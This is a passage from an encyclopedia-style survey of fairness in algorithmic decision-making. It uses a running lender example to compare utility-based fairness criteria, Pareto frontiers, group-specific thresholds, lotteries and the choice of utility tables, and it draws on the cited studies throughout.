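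According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. But their own argument links the decision-maker's concern to the decision threshold, which is a better measure where it can be estimated because, unlike the ratio, it doesn't depend on the base rate.

Hellman's separation of belief from action seems too sharp. If the lender believes that an applicant's chance of repaying is 0.55 when the true chance is 0.75, it will refuse her, and correcting the belief would change how it treats her. But Hellman is right that accurate beliefs don't settle how the lender should weigh its mistakes.

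Hellman prefers to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not black ones. She argues that American law allows more of this than many designers assume. In the running example, perfect predictions would eliminate the lender's mistakes and raise average utility from 6.08 to 8 in group 1 and from 3.20 to 5 in group 2, but the utility gap would grow slightly, from 2.88 to 3.

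### Can a prediction be unjust before anyone acts on it?

Babic, Johnson King, Long and Hellman all focus on how a decision-maker treats people. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that the predictive model itself can be unjust, apart from the decisions it leads to. Under their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

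This argument is based on how unequal societies produce knowledge. Engineers and researchers often treat the experience of advantaged people as normal, so cameras, medical studies and censuses work less well for everyone else. For instance, exam-monitoring software may perform worse for students with darker skin partly because of how cameras handle light. A model built on such tools and data results from injustice and helps sustain it. The wrong is worse if the poor performance has an objectionable cause or if a powerful organization endorses the model. It is less serious if the cause is an innocent statistical one, such as inframarginality.

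Whether the fictional lender's model performs worse for group 2 depends on the measure. At the threshold of 0.6, it leads to 20 mistakes in each group. But the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) is somewhat higher in group 2, at 0.155 compared with 0.118 in group 1. This is partly because repayment is harder to predict in a group where half the people repay than in one where 80% do. Predicting the group's base rate for everyone would give errors of 0.25 in group 2 and 0.16 in group 1, so the model improves on that simple guess by more in group 2.

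Under Lazar and Stone's principle, whether the model is unjust therefore depends on what the lender could have done. It is unjust if adding records of rent payments would identify some of the ten good applicants the lender rejects in group 2 without making predictions for group 1 much worse. An engineer could discover this before the lender made any loans.

Lazar and Stone give several reasons for judging models separately from decisions. A lender might defend its decisions by pointing to its predictions, but that defense would be circular if the predictions could be judged only by the decisions. Engineers who adjust a model to bring about their own idea of a just society may also bypass the people with the authority to decide such matters. Lazar and Stone propose testing a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has that authority.

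The separation can't be complete, because which thresholds are reasonable depends on the consequences of mistakes. If the threshold is 0.6, someone whose true probability is 0.65 loses the loan when the model estimates 0.55, while larger errors far from the threshold may change nothing. A model with a smaller average error could easily be worse for applicants if its errors lay near the threshold. Lazar and Stone themselves say that justice in decisions matters more than justice in predictions.

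### One set of loans, two lenders

The table below applies these views to the running example and to a second lender that makes the same loans but, out of distaste for group 2, requires a 0.8 chance of repayment from its applicants.

| What has to be fair | Threshold of 0.6 for both groups | Threshold of 0.8 for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, with equality as the standard | Unfair, with a gap of 2.88 | Unfair, with the same gap |
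| The lender's relative concern (Babic and Johnson King) | Fair | Unfair |
| The weight given to applicants' interests (Long) | Fair if errors cost both groups the same and the model is accurate enough | Unfair, unless errors justify the higher threshold |
| The ratio of errors (Hellman) | Ratios of 4 and 1 call for an investigation | The same |
| The predictive model (Lazar and Stone) | Unjust if the lender could reasonably improve it for a disadvantaged group 2 | The same |

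The lenders differ only under the views about concern and about applicants' interests, and neither view can be applied using the loan records alone. Someone who cares only about outcomes could correctly reply that the second lender's distaste hasn't hurt any of these 200 applicants. But that lender will refuse the next person from group 2 who has a 0.7 chance of repaying, even though the loan would be worth 4.6 to her on average and the lender would have profited from it.

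## What does fairness cost the decision-maker?

The fictional lender loses no profit by satisfying maximin, which requires making the worse-off group as well off as possible. Equal average utility would cost it a third of its profit. The table gives its total profit from the 200 applicants under several aims, assuming it meets each in the most profitable way.

| Aim | Profit | Group 1's average | Group 2's average | Utility gap |
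|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 166 | 6.08 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Maximin, equal opportunity or equalized odds | 166 | 6.08 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Predictive parity | 150 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Statistical parity | 142 | 6.08 | 2.84 | 3.24 |
| Equal average utility | 111 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds don't reduce the lender's utility here, but only because the lender's decisions already happen to satisfy them. With other applicants, these requirements could reduce the lender's utility substantially.

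### The Pareto frontier

A regulator could also ask for less than full equality. Each time the lender rejects one of the 68 best applicants in group 1, it loses 1.71 in profit and narrows the utility gap by 0.089. Halving the gap to 1.44 would therefore cost it about 27, and closing the gap about 55. These options form a straight line on a graph of profit against the gap. Economists call this line a Pareto frontier. Each rule on it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

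Statistical parity falls well short of this frontier. It lowers the lender's profit by 24 and widens the gap to 3.24, whereas giving up the same profit by rejecting applicants in group 1 would narrow the gap to 1.62. But the frontier depends on the fairness score. If the score is the difference in acceptance rates, statistical parity is on the frontier, because no other rule with equal rates earns more. If the score is the worse-off group's average, the frontier shrinks to a single point, because the most profitable rule is also the best one for group 2.

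A rule can be on the frontier without being good. The frontier shows the least the decision-maker must give up to reach a given fairness score, but the score may not be worth that loss. Every step from 166 down to 111, for example, is levelling down.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out how a court deciding which defendants to detain before trial can satisfy each of three fairness rules with the least loss of utility. The first rule, statistical parity, requires equal detention rates across races. The second, which they call predictive equality, requires equal rates across races among defendants who would not commit a violent crime. The third requires equal rates across races among defendants with similar numbers of past convictions. Under each rule, the court should detain defendants whose risk is above a threshold that differs by race. Under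 the third rule, the threshold also depends on past convictions.

The proof for predictive equality uses an exchange argument. Suppose the court detains some low-risk defendants and releases some riskier ones of the same race. If it instead releases the low-risk defendants, most of whom are harmless, it can detain a larger number of the riskier ones without jailing more harmless people than before, which prevents more crime.

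They estimated the cost using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, assuming that the court detains 30% of them under every rule.

| Rule | Estimated increase in violent crime | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Equal rates given past convictions | 4% | 10% |

A single threshold is the safest rule, but it detains 40% of black defendants compared with 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The crime figures come from arrests, which may reflect where the police look, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a problem for violent crime than for minor offences.

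### Rejecting the best applicants

Under these three rules, the decision-maker always selects the people it most wants from each group first. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) reports that predictive parity can reverse this order.

Predictive parity requires the same share of borrowers to repay in each group. Fixing that share also fixes the lender's average profit per loan, so the lender wants to make as many loans as it can. Suppose the share is 56% and one group has a base rate of 60%. Lending to everyone in that group would make the repayment rate too high. The lender has to reject some people to lower the rate, and it gives up the fewest loans by rejecting those most likely to repay.

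In their example, a lender earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it lends to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.3. It has 20,000 applicants from a group with a base rate of 39% and 2,000 from a group with a base rate of 60%. With the same threshold for both groups, 51% of borrowers repay in the large group and 63% in the small one. The most profitable way to equalize these rates is to raise the large group's threshold to 0.37 and, in the small group, lend to everyone except people whose probability of repaying is above 0.84. The repayment rate is then 56% in both groups. If the groups were equally large, the lender would accept the best applicants first in both, with a threshold of 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and 0.08 for the other. The lender refuses the small group's best applicants because there are so few of them that it loses little profit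 by doing so.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz call a rule fair within a group if everyone it accepts has a higher success probability than everyone it rejects from that group. The rule in the small group does the opposite. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying gets no loan, while someone with a 0.1 chance gets one. The lender refuses the first applicant to lower an average, not because of any risk she poses, and she could improve her chance of getting a loan by becoming less likely to repay it.

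### Wilms and Heitz's theorem

These earlier results each concern a particular rate and mostly require full equality. Wilms and Heitz prove a more general theorem about the frontier between the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. It has four main conditions:

- The decision-maker would accept the good and reject the bad if it knew who they were.
- Everyone in a group has the same utility table, though the subjects' tables can differ between groups.
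- The fairness score is a single number that depends only on the groups' average utilities, which may cover all members or only, for example, those in the good state.
- The decision-maker can use a different rule for each group.

Every Pareto-optimal rule then applies a threshold to the success probability in each group. It may accept everyone above the threshold or everyone below it. The theorem covers equality, maximin, priority to the worse-off and sufficiency, including partial versions of each. It doesn't cover equalized odds, which needs two scores at once, or utilities that vary from person to person.

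The proof is another exchange argument. Suppose the fictional lender makes some loans in group 1 to people with an even chance of repaying and refuses some of the group's best applicants. It could replace nine of those loans, worth 1 each to the borrowers, with one loan to one of the best applicants, worth 8.94. Group 1's average would hardly change, but the lender would earn 6.2 more. Wilms and Heitz show that any rule that isn't a threshold allows a profitable exchange that leaves the group's average exactly the same. The fairness score depends only on the averages, so it doesn't change either. The original rule therefore can't have been on the frontier.

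However, when the lender's threshold equals the applicants' break-even probability, as in the cancer drug example, exchanges gain nothing, and threshold rules are only tied for best.

Wilms and Heitz find the frontier by trying every combination of thresholds. With 1,000 possible thresholds and two directions for each of two groups, there are four million rules to try. This requires only the distribution of success probabilities within each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's probability. A lender still needs good individual predictions to apply one of the rules.

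### When does it pay to turn away the best?

If acceptance is better for everyone or worse for everyone, whatever their success probability, the rules on the frontier always accept the people most likely to succeed first. The order can change only when the break-even probability lies between 0 and 1.

The cases in the proof also imply that a lender has more reason to turn away the best applicants if it is less cautious than they are. The fictional lender's threshold is above its applicants' break-even probability, so it would turn away the best only if it had to push a group's average below what the group would get with no loans at all. The high-interest lender described earlier is less cautious than its borrowers. It gains 6 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its threshold is 0.33, while its borrowers gain 6 or lose 8, so their break-even probability is 0.57.

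If this lender maximizes profit, it lends to everyone in group 1 and to the 50 best applicants in group 2 (assuming it refuses the 18 people exactly at its threshold). It earns 630, and the groups average 3.20 and 1.60. Group 2's average can't go any higher, so equality requires halving group 1's. Here are three ways to do that.

| Rule for group 1 | Who gets a loan | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
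| Accept only the most promising | About 31 of the 68 best | 379 |
| Toss a coin for each applicant | About half of everyone | 420 |
| Turn away the most promising | About 37 of the 68 best and all 32 others | 461 |

The last rule is the most profitable because it lets the lender make the groups exactly equal by lowering one group's average utility. Refusing one of the best applicants removes 5.2 from the group's total utility and costs the lender 5.5. Refusing someone with an even chance of repaying costs 1.5 but *raises* the total by 1, because the loan would probably have hurt them. The cheapest way to lower the average is therefore to keep the harmful loans and cancel some of the most beneficial ones.

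In Wilms and Heitz's own example, the decision-maker is also less cautious than its subjects, and every rule on the frontier with a gap below 0.18 is of this kind. Wilms and Heitz note that a complicated algorithm could end up using such a rule without its designers noticing.

### Experiments with German loans

Gupta and colleagues calculated frontiers for five datasets, including the German credit data, which they used to compare men and women. For the applicants' utilities, they used the values from Hertweck and colleagues' loan example (u_AG = 10, u_AB = −5, u_RG = −1 and u_RB = 0). The lender earned simple interest on a repaid loan and lost 1% of the amount lent on a default (the published table omits the minus sign).

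With separate rules for men and women, the lender could satisfy a Rawlsian (maximin) aim and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all inequality between the groups left it with less than 75%. For the fictional lender, the figures were 100% and 67%. Maximin takes little or no utility from either lender because lending to people who will repay benefits both the lender and the worse-off group, while equality may require the lender to give up good loans to the other group.

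The exact percentages deserve little weight. The neural network that predicted repayment was right about 98% of the applicants it was trained on but only 72% of new ones. Since 70% of the borrowers in these data were good risks, predicting that everyone would repay would have been about as accurate. The percentages also depend on the assumption that the bank loses only 1% of the sum on a default, which is very little. Gupta and colleagues credit this table to Hertweck and colleagues, but the bank in Hertweck and colleagues' version loses the whole sum. For a one-year loan at 10% interest, the threshold is 0.09 if the bank loses 1% on a default and 0.91 if it loses everything.

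Gupta and colleagues also tried randomized rules, under which an applicant's chance of a loan rises smoothly with their success probability. The chance might be 27% at a success probability of 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.6. They measured how much of the area between the worst and the best possible trade-offs each kind of rule could cover when the aim was equality.

| Rules | Same applicants: thresholds | Same applicants: randomized | New applicants: thresholds | New applicants: randomized |
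|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| A rule for each group | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Randomizing helped in every case, but when one rule applied to everyone, most of the advantage disappeared on new applicants. Under maximin, randomizing made almost no difference.

Randomising can help because a lender that tosses a coin to choose between two rules has an expected profit equal to the average of their profits. Each group's utility is also an average, so the utility gap is at most the average of the two gaps, and smaller if the rules favour different groups. Suppose the fictional lender has to use one cut-off for everybody. It can earn 166 with a gap of 2.88, or have no gap by lending to nobody, and no cut-off gives it a useful compromise. If it gives each applicant above 0.6 a one-in-two chance of a loan, it earns 83 and the gap is 1.44.

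Lotteries fill in places where the frontier for threshold rules bends inwards. A search for the best thresholds can easily miss those places, because the common method of maximizing a weighted sum never finds them. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) makes this point about a frontier between two fairness measures.

Gupta and colleagues argue that when the aim is equality, randomizing helps if the lender gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one, and otherwise makes little difference. The second claim can't be true in general, because the fictional lender gains 2 from a good decision and loses 3 from a bad one, yet still benefits from a lottery when it uses a single cut-off.

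### Do lenders need lotteries?

Wilms and Heitz allow randomized rules in their theorem and prove that the frontier can be reached without them. Gupta and colleagues find that randomized rules do better than thresholds. Both results can be right because the two papers compare different sets of rules.

Some of Gupta and colleagues' rules treat both groups alike, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. When the fictional lender can treat the groups separately, it reduces the gap to 1.44 by rejecting 16 people in group 1 and still earns about 139, compared with 83 under the lottery.

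Their group-specific thresholds are also limited because they only accept people above the threshold. In the German example, the applicants' break-even probability is 5/(5 + 11), or about 0.31, and the lender's threshold is lower at any ordinary interest rate. This case is therefore like that of the high-interest lender, for which tossing a coin was better than accepting only the most promising applicants but worse than turning those applicants away. A randomized rule gets some of the savings because it refuses some of the best applicants by chance.

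The theorem also assumes that success probabilities are spread out smoothly. The fictional lender has 68 applicants in group 1 with exactly the same probability, so no threshold can accept just 36 of them. The lender needs a lottery or some arbitrary way of choosing.

Lotteries may be fairer even where they aren't needed. The high-interest lender would earn 41 less by using a lottery than by turning away its best applicants, but nobody in group 1 would be refused a loan for being too reliable.

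### Can a fairness rule make everyone worse off?

In the running example, statistical parity is worse for the lender and both groups than making no extra loans in group 2 and accepting everyone in group 1. Under that alternative, the lender would earn 150 instead of 142, group 1 would average 6.40 instead of 6.08, and group 2 would average 3.20 instead of 2.84.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness rules typically lead to *strongly Pareto dominated* policies, meaning that some feasible alternative is better according to every utility function in a given set. Their main example is a college that can't admit everyone and whose staff disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. They prove that several common rules almost always lead to a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than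 one the college could have admitted, so all the staff would prefer that alternative. One rule forces the college to admit every applicant with equal probability.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) provides part of the explanation. It proves that an admissions policy can be efficient in this setting only if it uses a threshold for each group. A fairness rule that no such policy satisfies therefore rules out every efficient policy.

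The first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) made a related argument for a single threshold. If the harms and benefits of decisions fall mostly within each community and are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. In lending, for example, a community that bears the losses from its own members' defaults does not benefit from a lower threshold that leads to more defaults.

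One reply is that "everyone" in the college example means the people who design the admissions policy. An applicant admitted only under the fairness rule is worse off under the alternative. In the running example, 18 people get loans because of statistical parity, and six of them repay their loans and gain 10 each.

The 2018 version also lists exceptions to its argument, including unequal costs, effects on other people and scarce resources. For example, if the fictional lender has money for only 100 loans, it can often help one group only by making the other worse off, and efficiency doesn't determine which division of the loans is right.

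A decision-maker can also use equality to choose among efficient policies instead of imposing it as a constraint on all policies. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) first discards any policy when another is better for one group and no worse for the other, then picks the least unfair of those that remain. With 100 loans, this method gives 50 to each group, as maximin does, and uses all the loans, which strict equality did not. The domination argument is therefore strong against fairness rules that allow no exceptions, but much weaker against giving equality some weight.

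### Less discriminatory alternatives

Wilms and Heitz connect the frontier to discrimination law. They write that one question in a lawsuit over unequal results is whether the decision-maker could have reached its goal with less inequality, and they cite a legal obligation to search for such *less discriminatory alternatives*. A decision system behind the frontier has such an alternative. The fictional lender's present rule has none that is equally profitable, if inequality is measured by the utility gap. But the lender could reduce the gap by about 3% if it gave up 1% of its profit, and a court can't determine from the frontier whether to require that.

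The choice of measure matters just as much. Statistical parity would count as a less discriminatory alternative if the court compared acceptance rates, but as a more discriminatory one if it compared average utilities.

The frontier can also leave out good alternatives, because it is calculated with the lender's information and the consequences of its decisions held fixed. Better information could move the whole frontier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts collect more data, or make mistakes less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

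Some alternatives on the frontier may be illegal because they use separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2017 that race-specific thresholds in an American court would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. The Equal Protection Clause doesn't bind private lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race or sex. The special credit programs that Lieli and White discuss would be an exception.

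Using group membership can make a prediction more accurate. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, according to the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Ignoring sex would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to the use of sex in such a tool, but it didn't decide whether this use violated equal protection.

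A ban on separate thresholds may be hard to enforce. Wilms and Heitz used American census data on income to examine an existing algorithm that searches for the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal acceptance rates. The algorithm had no access to the protected attribute, but when it reduced the difference in acceptance rates to five percentage points, it was in effect applying a lower threshold to one group than to the other. This is possible because other features can reveal who belongs to which group. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such a system like one with openly separate thresholds. If it doesn't, a lender that may not set separate thresholds in its lending policy could still apply them in effect through its software.

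## Where do the utility numbers come from?

The running example assigns the applicant a utility of 10 for a repaid loan and −8 for a default because those numbers keep the arithmetic simple. A regulator auditing a real lender would have to find its own numbers, which it could base on money, health statistics, people's stated preferences, their actual choices, or expert judgement.

### Five sources

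Money is the easiest to measure, and Fadina and Schmidt use it for their college and mortgage examples. But an equal sum generally means more to a poor person, as Bernoulli observed, so a table in dollars can understate what a poorer group loses. *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) discusses a proposal to compare the average financial impact of wrongful refusals in each group, adjusted for each applicant's wealth. Two groups with equal refusal rates can still differ in this impact if refusals do more damage in one of them. The regulator still has to decide how the damage depends on wealth, which bank records don't determine.

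Health economists have come closest to agreeing on a common unit. The cancer drug example used disability-adjusted life years. A related measure, the quality-adjusted life year, gives a year of full health the value 1 and death the value 0, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7. The values in between come from people's opinions and depend on who is asked. Most sighted people think going blind would be terrible, partly because they imagine having to relearn how to get around. Suppose they rate a year of blindness at 0.6 and blind people rate it at 0.9. Ten extra years for a blind patient then count as 6 or 9, compared with 10 for a sighted patient, so both ratings give less value to extending a blind person's life.

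A regulator could also ask applicants about their preferences, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. It would ask an applicant for the lowest probability of repaying at which she would want the loan. This is her break-even probability, p, so p / (1 − p) is the ratio of her loss to her gain, as it was for a lender's threshold. An answer of 4/9 gives 0.8, which matches a loss of 8 and a gain of 10. An answer of 2/3 gives 2, which would put a default at −20 for the same gain. Few applicants can answer that precisely about a default they have never experienced, and Allais's example suggests that some people's answers won't fit any table of utilities. Applicants who know what the regulator will do with their answers may also exaggerate.

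Many economists trust what people choose more than what they say. Applying for a loan seems to show that the applicant expects to gain from it. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz assume this in *Protecting the Protected Group*, on the grounds that no rational person would otherwise apply. But in the running example, 32 people in group 2 applied with a one-in-eight chance of repaying. If they know their chances and a repaid loan is worth 10 to them, a default can't be worse than −10/7, or about −1.4. A regulator who reasoned this way would conclude that defaults hardly matter to these applicants. They may instead be overestimating their chances, and we can't tell from the applications alone which explanation is right.

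Even a well-informed choice shows only what someone wants. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that people's satisfaction from an object isn't always proportional to their desire for it, and that they sometimes desire things that don't satisfy them at all. The British payday borrowers whose finances got worse, for example, had wanted their loans. Pigou complained that some economists used "utility" for both desire and satisfaction, and he reserved the word for satisfaction.

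Most research on fairness relies on experts, who write down numbers that seem plausible. Hertweck and colleagues did this for their loan example, and Gupta and colleagues then used the same numbers with German credit data. The advantage is that anyone can see the numbers and test how much depends on them. With rejection at 0, the fictional lender's utility gap is

0.24 × u_AG − 0.06 × u_AB.

So group 2 is worse off under any shared table in which a repaid loan is good and a default is bad. The claim that statistical parity would hurt group 2 depends more on the exact values, because it is false if a default's utility is above −5. But this test changes the table for both groups at once, and a mistake about only one group's utilities can matter more.

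### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose a regulator doubles every number in group 2's table, so that a repaid loan is worth 20 and a default −16. The break-even probability is still 0.44, and everyone in the group would make the same choices as before. In decision theory the two tables are equivalent, because the unit of a person's utility is arbitrary. But group 2's average rises from 3.20 to 6.40, which is above group 1's 6.08. The regulator could not learn which table to use from any choice a member of group 2 might make.

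The economist Lionel Robbins made this problem famous in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that observation can't establish whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so adding them together relies on a value judgement. He still accepted that economists could compute totals. In the preface to the second edition, he wrote that figures like national income rest on assumptions that are "essentially conventional in character", and that this is no objection if economists understand what they are assuming. An article in Mises Wire notes that he never called comparisons between people meaningless, and in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) he described the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists as very slender. On his view, a regulator may report that group 2 is 2.88 worse off, but should admit that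 the figure is partly a value judgement.

John Harsanyi was more optimistic in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Under his version of the veil of ignorance, someone judging the fictional lender would imagine an equal chance of being each of the 200 applicants, with that applicant's tastes, circumstances and loan or refusal. To average the results, she would have to decide whether it is better to be Ann with a repaid loan or Bob with one. Harsanyi thought such judgements become more objective as people know more about the individuals. A lender's files contain income and past debts but very little about how a loan would affect someone's life, so a regulator who followed his approach would still rely heavily on judgement.

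Giving everyone the same utility table is also a judgement, and one reason to doubt it is Amartya Sen's point that people can do different things with the same resources. For example, a car loan is worth more to someone who can't get to work by bus. Here is what happens to the running example if only the value of a repaid loan in group 2 changes.

| Value of a repaid loan in group 2 | Group 2's average | Utility gap | Total effect of 18 extra loans to group 2 |
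|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.20 | 2.88 | −36 |
| 15 | 5.20 | 0.88 | −6 |
| 20 | 7.20 | −1.12 | +24 |

If a repaid loan is worth 20 to people in group 2, group 1 becomes worse off, although the lender's decisions are the same and group 1's average is still 6.08. Statistical parity, which adds the 18 loans, now helps group 2. Other differences between the groups could have the opposite effect. If a repaid loan stays at 10 but a default lowers utility by 20 for people in group 2 because they have no family money to fall back on, their average drops to 2.00 and the gap grows to 4.08.

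Some researchers make groups comparable by rescaling their utilities. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe a common method in economics, called relative welfare, that sets the highest welfare each group could reach to 1. They show that it leads to equal opportunity if only repaid loans count. In group 1, 80% of applicants would repay, so each repaid loan is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25. In group 2, 50% would repay, so each is worth 1/0.5 = 2. The averages are then equal:

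Group 1: 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8

Group 2: 0.40 × 2 = 0.8

Baumann and colleagues derived equal opportunity by comparing only people who would repay. Here the comparison includes everyone, but a repaid loan counts 1.6 times as much in group 2 as in group 1, only because fewer people in group 2 would repay. A lower repayment rate is not evidence that those who do repay benefit more from a loan.

### An experiment with three tables

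Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) studied which utilities people choose when asked. They told 109 science and engineering students in Zurich about an American employment agency that uses software to decide which unemployed people get job coaching. In this scenario, nobody finds a job without coaching. People with a job earn $150,000 a year, and everyone else receives $75,000 in benefits. The agency coaches 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black ones.

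Fifty-four of the students, selected at random, chose directly among four ways to compare the two groups. The other 55 first chose one of three utility tables that valued every outcome at either 0 or 1. Then they decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job with coaching. Kandul and colleagues suggested, as a reason for the narrower comparison, that coaching the others wastes money.

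| Outcomes worth 1 | Students who chose the table | Of these, counted only people who would find a job |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching, with or without a job afterwards | 15 | 7 |
| Coaching followed by a job | 25 | 15 |
| Any correct decision by the agency | 15 | 9 |

Kandul and colleagues expected the second table to be the most popular, and it was. It is also the only one that matches the incomes in the scenario, because people who find no job receive the same benefits whether or not they had coaching. Yet 30 of the 55 students chose another table. Those who chose the first may have thought that coaching builds skills or confidence. The third is harder to defend, because it implies that people who wouldn't find a job benefit from a refusal. A few students said that a correct decision improved these people's wellbeing but didn't explain how.

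The counts are small enough that the students could have been choosing tables at random. The 24 to 31 split between comparing everyone and comparing only those who would find a job could also be due to chance. About 62% of the students guessed that their own table would be the most popular, so an expert who writes down a table may overestimate how many people agree with it.

The next table gives the final comparisons from both groups of students. The figures for the unguided students follow from the paper's published totals.

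| What the student compared between groups | Unguided | Guided | Guided, if all choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Share coached (statistical parity) | 14 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Share coached among those who would find a job (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 | 27.5 |
| Share coached who then found a job, out of everyone | 4 | 10 | 9.2 |

The last row compares average utility under the most popular table, and Kandul and colleagues conclude that their guidance made people more likely to choose this comparison. However, the unguided students saw all four comparisons at once, while the guided students first chose a table and then saw only two, one of which was always equal opportunity. A guided student who answered at random would therefore choose equal opportunity half the time, and the actual results are close to what random answers would produce.

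The increase from 4 to 10 is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A z-score measures how large a difference is relative to what chance would typically produce. The paper reports a z-score of 3.28, but the counts in its table give about 1.7, below the usual standard of 1.96. So the experiment is good evidence that the order of the questions can change which rule people choose, but not that thinking about utility changes their choice.

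Finally, the students calculated their chosen comparison and rated the agency's fairness on a seven-point scale. Guidance made no clear difference to the ratings. Everyone rated the same decisions, but students who had compared accuracy, where the groups were 5 points apart, gave an average of 4.2, while those who had chosen the last comparison, where the groups were 23 points apart, gave an average of 2.5. The students picked their own comparisons, so other differences between them may explain part of this, but a regulator that chooses a measure with a small gap may well make a system look fairer.

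### When a regulator assumes the wrong utilities

A regulator that assumes the wrong utilities can hurt the group it wants to protect. Ben-Porat and colleagues model a regulator that requires two groups to have equal average utility, based on the utilities it assumes. A bank then complies in the most profitable way. In their example, the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so without the requirement it would accept people whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. The numbers below are for 84 applicants in each group.

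| Group | Chance of repaying | Applicants | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 56 | 42 | Accept |
| A | 1/4 | 28 | 7 | Reject |
| B | 1 | 28 | 28 | Accept |
| B | 0 | 56 | 0 | Reject |

Every loan is really worth 1 to the borrower, even if she defaults, so group B is worse off because only a third of its members get loans, compared with two thirds of group A. But the regulator assumes that only good applicants benefit, and imposes equal opportunity. By this standard group B is better off, because the bank accepts all 28 good applicants in group B but only 42 of the 49 in group A.

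The bank could raise group A's rate by lending to that group's 28 riskier applicants, but it would lose 35. It would lose only 4 by refusing four of the perfectly reliable applicants in group B. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 6/7 among good applicants, and group B's true average would fall from 28/84 to 24/84.

The rule did harm because the regulator was wrong about which group was worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the same group is worse off under both the assumed and true utilities, the rule never hurts that group, even if the assumed numbers are otherwise inaccurate. The proof starts from the bank's most profitable policy for each group. Each further step that moves a group's average away from that policy costs the bank more than the last, so the bank loses least when the two averages meet somewhere between their starting points. The bank therefore never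 lowers the average of the group that started behind. It keeps all its existing loans to that group and may add more. The group can't end up worse off as long as each added loan is worth at least zero to the borrower on average.

That last condition comes from the assumption that nobody applies for a loan she expects to be bad for her. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that their results would still hold without it, but the running example is a counterexample. A regulator that imposes statistical parity in effect assumes that every loan is worth 1. It correctly identifies group 2 as worse off, but the 18 extra loans lower the group's average. So the regulator has to know both which group is worse off and whether the extra loans would benefit the people who get them.

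If the regulator is wrong about which group is worse off, the rule can at best leave the worse-off group where it was. Ben-Porat and colleagues also calculate how much error the assumed utilities can have without causing this mistake. If every assumed utility is within a factor of α of the true one, the regulator is sure to identify the right group when one group's assumed average is more than α² times the other's. For example, suppose the assumed averages are 6 and 3. If α is 1.4, the true averages could be as close as 6/1.4 = 4.3 and 3 × 1.4 = 4.2, with the first group still ahead. If α is 1.5, they could be 4 and 4.5, which would reverse the order.

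### Would anyone prefer another group's treatment?

Economists who study how to divide things fairly often use a standard that needs no comparison between people's utilities. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer what someone else received. In symbols, for any two people i and j,

u_i(i's outcome) ≥ u_i(j's outcome).

Envy-freeness compares a person's utility for their own outcome with the same person's utility for someone else's outcome, so doubling all of that person's utilities makes no difference. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with equitability, which requires everyone to have the same utility. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, one person values only outcome A and another values only outcome B. If both receive B, neither envies the other, but the first has a utility of 0 and the second has a utility of 1.

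Hossain and colleagues consider envy-freeness too strict for loans. If everyone wants a loan, the lender has to accept everybody, reject everybody, or give everybody the same chance. But in the running example, if applicants know their chances of repaying, the 50 people the lender refuses in group 2 have no reason to envy borrowers, because a loan would make them worse off on average. Only the 32 people it refuses in group 1 have a reason for envy. Lending to them, which priority to the worse-off also required, would make the decisions envy-free but widen the utility gap.

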